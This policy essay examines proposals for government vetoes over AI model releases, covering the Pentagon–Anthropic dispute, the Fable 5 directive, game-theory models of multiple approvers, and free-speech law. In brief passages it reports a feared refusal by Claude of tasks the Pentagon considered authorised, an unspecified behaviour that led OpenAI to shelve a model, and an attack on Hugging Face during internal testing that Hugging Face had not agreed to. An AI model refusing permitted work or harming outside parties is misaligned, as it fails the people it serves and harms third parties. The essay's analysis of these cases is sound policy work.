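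A shared vote still seems remote. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Some testing already involves foreign governments. British government researchers tested the safeguards of Fable 5, an American model, but had no vote on its release.

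Foreign governments can restrict models in their own markets, through measures such as the European Commission's power of recall and China's registration rule. But a developer can still release a blocked model elsewhere, and if it publishes the weights, people in the market where the model is blocked may be able to download them from abroad.

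## How approval schemes are abused, evaded or left with gaps

### Vetoes as bargaining chips

Anyone whose consent a developer needs can ask for something in return, whether a stronger safeguard or something unrelated to the model. Castro illustrates the danger with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the Pentagon could stop buying from the company but could not stop it from selling to everyone else. A government with a veto over releases could have held up every new Anthropic model until the company gave in.

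The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, and that September it insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Defence contractors could then no longer use Claude in Pentagon work.

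The government's stated reason for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk was that the company might alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

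In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had struck down the designation under the other law. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance' in criticizing the government", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

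Lin's finding is the best evidence that American officials have used a power over an AI developer to punish it for its views. But the finding concerns purchasing, and it does not prove that the June directive against Fable 5 had the same motive. The two rulings also show that leverage is hard to prove, because officials usually have a plausible security reason, and one court may accept it even after another has found that officials in the same dispute wanted to punish the developer.

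The Center for American Progress describes two other hypothetical abuses of a secret review. Officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or they could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

### Why several vetoes cost more than one

A body that uses its veto as leverage does more damage when other bodies also have vetoes. James Buchanan and Yong Yoon explained why in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), which models an anticommons, a resource that goes underused because too many people can keep others out. It is the reverse of a commons, such as an open fishing ground, which people overuse because nobody can exclude anyone else. One of their examples of an anticommons is a car park that drivers can enter only with a ticket from each of several independent sellers.

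Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth between 0 and 100 units to its developer, with every value equally likely, and that several bodies can veto the release but don't know its value. Each body names the concession it wants in return for its approval. If the others ask for *S* in total, a body that asks for *p* gets it with probability (100 − *S* − *p*)/100, so its best demand is (100 − *S*)/2. When all *n* bodies reason this way, each asks for 100/(*n* + 1).

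| Bodies with a veto | Each asks for | Total demand | Releases that go ahead | Average total the bodies collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33% | 22.2 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 17% | 13.9 |

Five bodies that each demand concessions for their approval block far more releases than one body would, and they collect fewer concessions in total. This happens because each body ignores what the others lose when its demand makes the developer give up on the release.

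A lower approval threshold removes most of this problem. If four of five approvals are enough, the developer can skip the most demanding body, so each body has a reason to ask for less than the others. Demands fall towards zero unless two bodies collude. But the model leaves out honest objections. A body that asks for better safeguards is doing its job, and a scheme needs a way to distinguish such requests from self-serving demands.

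### Companies that can afford to wait

A start-up with $120 million that spends $20 million a month uses up a third of its money during a 60-day hold. A large company can keep selling its older models, and it may also know which officials to contact. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, quoted on the Mythos dispute in thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, argues that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders.

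This argument is convincing, but the disputes of 2026 can't test it, because they involved only two companies, both large. Longer waits for newcomers would not by themselves prove favouritism either, because an honest agency would also work faster on a model from a developer whose earlier models it had tested.

Exempting small companies, as the American bills do, avoids the problem but lets a small company release a dangerous model without review. That risk will grow if training a capable model becomes cheaper.

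### Reviewers who need the developer's goodwill

Evaluators paid by the developer have a reason to find little wrong, and unpaid evaluators can have the same reason if the developer is free to withdraw their access.

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hire the auditors who measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and that the factories polluted less.

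Rechecking would be harder for AI than for pollution, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney. The tests for harm from AI models are contested and underdeveloped in some fields, according to an essay in Just Security. AI evaluators therefore have more room to make favourable judgements that nobody can prove wrong. This makes it more important to pay them independently, but also makes independent payment less likely to be enough.

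### When every body relies on the others

Reviewers may check a model less carefully if they know that others will check it too. Suppose that a careful check by any one body would find a model's danger. The check takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 10 units on average to that body if nobody else checks. A single reviewer would always check. With *n* reviewers, each skips the check with the probability *q* that makes checking and skipping equally attractive, so 10 × *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1. The chance that nobody checks is *qⁿ*, which is 1 percent with two bodies, 5.6 percent with five and 7.7 percent with ten.

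The result is much worse if five bodies also share the blame, so that each cares only a fifth as much about a mistake. The chance that nobody checks is then 42 percent, and with ten bodies, none gains anything by checking.

### Releases that no reviewer sees

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptical observers rated it highly. The White House framework completed in August did not cover open models and relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. The policy consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models.

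The United States could ban American companies from offering K3, but people could still run copies they had already downloaded. Another Just Security essay argues that export controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when developers around the world publish and adapt models.

A veto can also push customers towards unreviewed models. Mondaq reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June directive, and questions whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI. A foreign company that switches to K3 for this reason gets a steadier supply, but from a developer outside American review.

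Exempting small updates from approval leaves a gap because their effects can add up. If an update that raises a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by up to 5 percent needs no new approval, 15 updates of 5 percent each would more than double the score (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). A small change in version number can also hide a large problem. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour that had not stopped it from releasing GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also change what a model does without changing its weights, by connecting it to new tools.

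Internal use escapes any review that starts at release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The table gives a sign and a remedy for each failure.

| Failure | What an observer would notice | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto used as leverage | A hold ends after a concession unrelated to the stated danger | Allow refusals only on listed grounds, with reasons that a court can review | Officials cannot act on a danger missing from the list |
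| Favour to large companies | Newcomers wait longer for models of similar ability | One deadline for everyone, and public money for small developers' tests | Public spending; less freedom to review urgent cases first |
| Dependent reviewers | Evaluators rarely find problems, and developers drop those that do | Random assignment, fees from a common fund and a legal right of access | Evaluators know each model less well |
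| Thin responsibility | Bodies approve within hours of one another and cite the same tests | Make each body answer publicly for one danger | Officials who fear blame refuse more safe models |
| Open and foreign models | Unreviewed models match the one under review | End the hold once they do, and spend on defences | Attackers get the capability anyway |
| Small updates | Many updates fall just below the limit | Compare each version with the last one fully reviewed | More reviews, and slower repairs |
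| Internal use | Staff use a model for months before outsiders hear of it | Begin the review before internal use | Slower research; more outsiders learn trade secrets |

### Whether a veto would restrict speech

Castro compares AI models to publishing and speech, which the United States has long refused to license in advance. American courts distrust rules that require official permission before someone speaks, known as prior restraints, more than penalties imposed afterwards. Before treating an approval requirement for AI models as a prior restraint, they would have to decide whether releasing a model counts as speech.

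Lawyers disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI models and what people make with them. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly instruct machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. Mark and Scher (2025) agree in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but think it probably protects training algorithms and the text that people produce with a model.

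Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that companies exercise a right of expression when they select training data and set safeguards. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's outputs are hard to understand as one person's message to another, because a chatbot may give an opinion that neither its user nor its maker holds.

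US courts have not settled whether the government can require a licence to publish code. In the 1990s a student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A trial judge ruled that code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the restrictions unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never finished, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

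If Rozenshtein is right about weights and Barthold about readers, the Constitution might protect accessing a model through a website more strongly than publishing its weights. That would help designers of approval schemes, who most need a veto over publishing weights.

Even if a model is speech, a veto could be lawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified study. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that a direct ban on publication must prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Courts are more lenient towards a licensing system, provided that it has four safeguards:

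- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The White House framework fails the first test as far as outsiders can tell, because its standards haven't been published. The FRONTIER Act would do better, since it puts the burden of proof on the Secretary of Commerce and lets courts hear constitutional claims early. The Senate draft and *Certified Safe* would put that burden on developers, which is natural for a scheme modelled on drug or aircraft approval but conflicts with the fourth safeguard if a model counts as speech.

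Whether a refusal survives in court also depends on its grounds. Mark and Scher expect a court to be strictest with rules aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. The government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. They think it could succeed, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They are less confident that the government could defend a rule based on the risk of losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

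*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends including speech protections in any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. That is sensible, since most of these protections also limit approvers' leverage over developers. But placing the burden of proof on the government has a serious drawback, because a government that must justify a refusal has to allow the release when the evidence is evenly balanced.

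### What an agency can do without a statute

A president cannot create a power to refuse releases just by signing an order. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, identify the Defense Production Act as the existing law most likely to let him require reviews. The Act lets the government put its own orders first in wartime industries, subsidise critical production and gather information from companies. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded in 2025, used the Act to require developers to test their models. Ball and Frazier argue that inspecting a company's books to find weak points in military supplies is very different from making it hand over a model for approval. They dismiss the emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act more quickly.

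Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They expect an approval scheme to need a new statute because, under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. They leave open whether emergency powers might suffice in a true emergency.

Ball and Frazier, writing five weeks before the directive against Fable 5, did not discuss export controls, the power Lutnick used to issue it. An agency without a suitable statute may therefore still be able to stop a model temporarily by using a law made for another purpose, then lift its order before a court rules. Castro points out that the government can also write conditions into its contracts with developers. A company can decline a contract, but the Pentagon dispute shows how much declining can hurt the company.

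### Whether the government should have a veto at all

Castro's strongest argument is that requiring permission to release a model turns technical decisions into political ones. Developers would then compete for official favour as well as on quality, while foreign companies released similar models anyway. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that official standards can create "a false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then stop improving. His main example is the American drone industry, which fell behind China's during years of approvals. The example is decent evidence that approvals slow an industry, but not that they make companies less careful.

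Ball and Frazier offer an alternative that needs no veto:

1. A developer lets CAISI test a model with new capabilities two or three weeks before general release.
2. If CAISI finds a serious cyber threat, it tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks.
3. CISA's director decides whether a significant incident is likely to occur imminently.
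4. If so, the director can use an existing emergency fund to help governments and companies find and repair their weaknesses.

The plan's proponents expect developers to agree to it, because a company that skipped the tests would look terrible after an attack and could provoke a mandatory law. The plan would achieve much of the purpose of delaying a cyber-capable model. It would do little about biological weapons, since the fund pays for repairing networks, and it has no way to stop a developer from launching a model despite an alarming test result. The summer of 2026 was not a fair test of the plan, because OpenAI had already seen what export controls had done to Anthropic when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6.

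The strongest reply to Castro is Transformer's point that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The earlier calculation showed that even an honest company will choose too low a standard if others bear most of the harm. Voluntary testing gives such a company better information but does not change its incentives.

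Castro's warning about politics strengthens the case for listed grounds, time limits and court review, but it does not refute this reply. In an essay, Thezvi supports this kind of review for the largest models but predicts that the government would build a bad one. People can therefore accept the case for a veto in principle and still oppose giving one to a particular administration.

Researchers could gather evidence on some of the dispute by measuring how soon foreign models match American ones, how many flaws defenders repair while a release is on hold, and how often government testers find dangers that developers missed. If rivals catch up within days and testers find nothing new, the case for a veto is weak, regardless of one's view of private power. The evidence of political misuse is stronger than it was a year ago because of Lin's ruling, but it comes from one administration and one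 company.

Other points depend on values. Measurement can't determine whether people who never agreed to a risk are entitled to have a public body decide on it, or how much freedom to publish is worth giving up for a lower chance of disaster. The burden of proof depends on both questions. People who agree on every fact about a model will still disagree about whether to release it in uncertain cases if some mainly fear censorship and others mainly fear catastrophe.
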